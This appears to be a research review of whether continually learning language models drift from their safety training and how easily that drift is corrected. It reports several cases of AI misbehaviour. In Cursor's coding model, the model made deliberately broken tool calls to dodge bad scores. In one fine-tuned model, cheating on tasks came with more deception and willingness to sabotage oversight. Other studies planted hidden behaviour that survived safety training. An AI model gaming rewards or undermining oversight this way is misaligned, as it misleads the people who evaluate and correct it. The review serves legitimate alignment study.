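Developers normally test and release a model, then leave its parameters unchanged until the next version. Continual learning would instead update the model as people use it, so safety training would no longer come last. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many alignment methods, including those based on reinforcement learning from feedback, assume a single fixed base model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model's safety training and its skills are stored in the same parameters, so a model that learns from its work could gradually overwrite what made it safe.

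The software company Cursor already trains its coding model in short cycles on users' reactions, as *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the parameters and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so running the process continuously would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

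The model found ways to hack this reward. The training code discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and it made fewer edits as a result. Cursor's engineers started to count broken calls as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

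Both repairs changed the objective rather than adding a little corrective training on top of a faulty reward. Both faults were also visible, at least to people who monitored the model's tool calls and how often it edited code. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulated test. That is plausible for broken code but less so for flattery, which users may reward, as the GPT-4o update showed.

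Some AI safety researchers suggest giving a continually learning model a small amount of character training, meaning training in stable traits such as honesty, before each daily redeployment. Cursor could add this step before the tests in its cycle, but Jackson and colleagues don't describe any character training or KL penalty. In the first invented model, the proposal would work if each round of character training removed a fixed share of the drift and covered the traits that were drifting.

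The nearest experimental evidence comes from mixing safety data into later training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, which raised the success rate of direct jailbreak attempts from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers added 3,000 samples from the original safety training to the same run, the rate was about 2% again. The extra samples also restored most of what the models had lost on tests of their values. They made up less than 5% of the data but were spread through the training, so a short burst of safety training at the end of each day might work differently.

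Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) show in *CLaaS* that updates during use can also strengthen a safety-related behaviour. Their 8-billion-parameter model had to obey several complex rules while another model tried to make it break them, adapting its attacks as it went. The model obeyed in 27.2% of cases without updates. After learning from 100 scenarios, it obeyed in 49.0% with PPO and in 75.2% with a method that also learns from written feedback. On scenarios from earlier in the sequence, it lost about 5 percentage points with PPO and about 4 with the other method.

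The training objective in *CLaaS* includes PPO's clipping but no penalty for moving away from the original model. The model improved because the reward measured rule-following directly. Fallah and colleagues didn't test whether behaviour the reward didn't measure stayed the same, and nothing in the objective would have preserved it.

A survey of continual learning, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), proposes an objective that does include such protection. Leaving out an optional term for stored records of past preferences, it is

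loss on current preferences + λ × distance from earlier aligned policies

The second term works like a KL penalty with a trusted reference, and λ sets its strength. It helps when the earlier models behaved well and the newest one doesn't. But according to the survey, developers should also be able to correct newly discovered faults and respond to new laws or changing norms. If the earlier models had the same fault, the second term makes it harder to correct.

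### Quick repairs of emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for easy repair comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. In a separate run, 35 steps of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

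At four examples per step, 35 steps use 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. By any of these counts, the repair used at most about 3% as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment. This shows that broad misalignment doesn't always need broad retraining. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and describe no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a penalised correction would have worked as well.

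On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined, but some hadn't fully returned to the original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have stopped the misalignment from spreading to other topics while leaving more of the original fault in place.

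Wang and colleagues have an explanation for why so little data was enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found a few features that became more active in the misaligned models. One of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If a handful of features drive many kinds of bad behaviour, a correction that affects those features can reduce all those behaviours at once. In that case, unlike in the second invented model, traits aren't independent, and correcting a visible one may also correct some hidden ones.

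The same paper also shows the risk of relying on a single test. The researchers trained another model, which learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A developer who used only the main test would have seen nothing to correct. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, so looking inside a network can reveal a change that a test of its answers misses, if someone knows which feature to watch.

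The fault in the main experiment was easy to detect because another model could grade it reliably, it appeared without extensive sampling, and the researchers already had prompts that brought it out. Wang and colleagues say their results don't mean that light fine-tuning can repair every kind of misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites two papers as showing several ways to realign such models quickly. But in one of them, by Kaczér and colleagues, the safeguards operated during the harmful training, so they prevented misalignment instead of undoing it.

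### Why refusals can return quickly

Guo and colleagues found that training on a few safety examples could restore refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data had broken them. Even without more training, starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could reduce the success rate of harmful requests by 50%. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

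To find out what had changed, they gave harmful requests to the aligned model and to the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. The refusal signal grew through the middle and late layers in both models, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher in the fine-tuned model. They then copied internal states from one model into the other, layer by layer, and found that the last layer had the most influence on which signal ended up stronger.

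On this account, the fine-tuning changed how the model used its knowledge of harm but left the knowledge largely intact. After the harmless fine-tuning, refusals had become about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in part of the final layer, while answers to science questions had become only 1.2 times as sensitive. This sensitivity makes refusals easy both to damage and to repair, so even if a few examples can repair a model, a few more may break it again.

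The fault was fully visible here because the test counts the harmful requests that a model answers. The fine-tuning that caused the fault used a supervised loss without a KL term, so the speed of the collapse isn't evidence that a KL penalty is weak.

### Repairs that were only partial

Other attempts left much more of the damage in place. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained each misaligned model on the same number of correct examples from the same subject. They graded the models' answers, and also asked each model which actions it would prefer and how harmful it thought it was. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on a scale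 from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, repaired | Code, misaligned | Code, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models had an average harmfulness score of 0.07, so the repair undid less than half of the increase from trivia and about half of the increase from code. The effect of the repair depended heavily on model size. The largest trivia model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model's went from 0.21 to 0.23, with no measurable improvement.

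The test was also much stricter than OpenAI's. Its 320 prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, and for each prompt Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses. A model that responds harmfully 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The stricter test may therefore explain some of the difference between a nearly complete repair and a partial one.

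The trivia models' stated intentions recovered far more than their behaviour did. Their self-reports of what they would prefer to do scored 0.09, which suggests the repair had almost succeeded, but their answers still scored 0.43. Vaugrante and colleagues emphasise that self-reports track real changes in alignment, and the correlations across all the models are strong. However, the trivia models' reports made them look much safer than they were after a correction, when a developer most needs to know how much harm is left. These repairs, too, used supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers mention no KL penalty.

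Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six training methods, first for making open models unsafe and then for making them safe again. Fine-tuning on just 13 harmful examples seriously damaged the safety of Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. The researchers then tried to repair misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with two datasets of several hundred examples each. Safety recovered only partly, and general ability usually fell slightly. The larger dataset, which covered more kinds of harm, worked better.

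DPO was the most effective repair method overall, though not for models made unsafe by two of the supervised methods. It also caused the largest loss of general ability. DPO is the only one of the six methods with a built-in KL penalty, and its reference is normally the model at the start of training, which in a repair is the misaligned model. Its success therefore suggests that a penalty for moving away from the drifted model isn't enough to make a correction fail. It doesn't show that the penalty helped, because the methods differ in other ways too.

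Corrective training sometimes made models worse. Most attempts to misalign Gemma 2 failed, and further safety training with three of the methods then raised its rate of unsafe answers. When Zhang and colleagues alternated between misaligning and realigning models over several rounds, the models' general ability declined and both tasks became harder. Frequent corrections can therefore do harm, so a developer should check that a model has drifted before correcting it.

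### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024; published version 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for resistance and defines two terms.

- Inverse alignment takes a model that developers have aligned on one dataset and, using a much smaller dataset, returns it to within a chosen distance of how it was before.
- A model is elastic with respect to its alignment training if some simple procedure and a much smaller dataset are enough to do this.

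Distance here means the difference in how well the models compress various datasets. A model that gives a text a higher probability can encode it in fewer bits, so compression measures how closely the model fits that text.

If alignment training is elastic in this sense, a small amount of later training can undo a large amount of it and return the model towards its pretrained behaviour. Drift would then be easier than correction, which the argument about drift requires.

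But by this definition, an elastic model returns easily to an earlier state, whether its behaviour then was good or bad. In OpenAI's experiment, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code moved GPT-4o away from its original aligned behaviour, and fewer than 200 examples of secure code brought it most of the way back. That looks like elasticity working in the developers' favour, though measured by behaviour instead of compression. Elasticity helps or hinders a correction depending on which behaviour the model learned first and more thoroughly. A model that learned bad behaviour in a brief fine-tuning run should be easier to correct than one that learned it in pretraining.

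The evidence is mixed even for alignment training. *Alignment Pretraining* tested for the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predict and found no sign of it when its models were trained on harmless data. Those models had learned good behaviour during pretraining, so the result fits the idea that what a model learns early is hard to undo. However, the researchers report this result only for their setup.

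In experiments from 2024, researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models and found that it survived later safety training. These are the clearest cases of resistance to correction. Such behaviour appears only under a specific condition, so a correction that never produces the condition has nothing to penalise. The same is true of the covertly bad responses in the earlier example, and the size of the update is not the obstacle in either case.

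### Whether a repair lasts

A successful correction can fade as training continues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several methods that stop cues in a prompt from swaying a model's answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each corrected model for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The fault partly returned in every case, and the corrected Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement.

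The original, uncorrected model also became more easily swayed after the same 125 steps, so those figures alone don't show that the corrections were shallow. When the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, the relapse in every Gemma model was too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. However, on cues that the corrective training hadn't covered, some of the corrected models worsened more than the original did.

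The new training would therefore have caused much of the apparent relapse in any version of the model. If a corrected fault returns, a developer should run the same training on the uncorrected model before deciding that the correction failed, because a stronger correction wouldn't remove a problem that the later training creates again.
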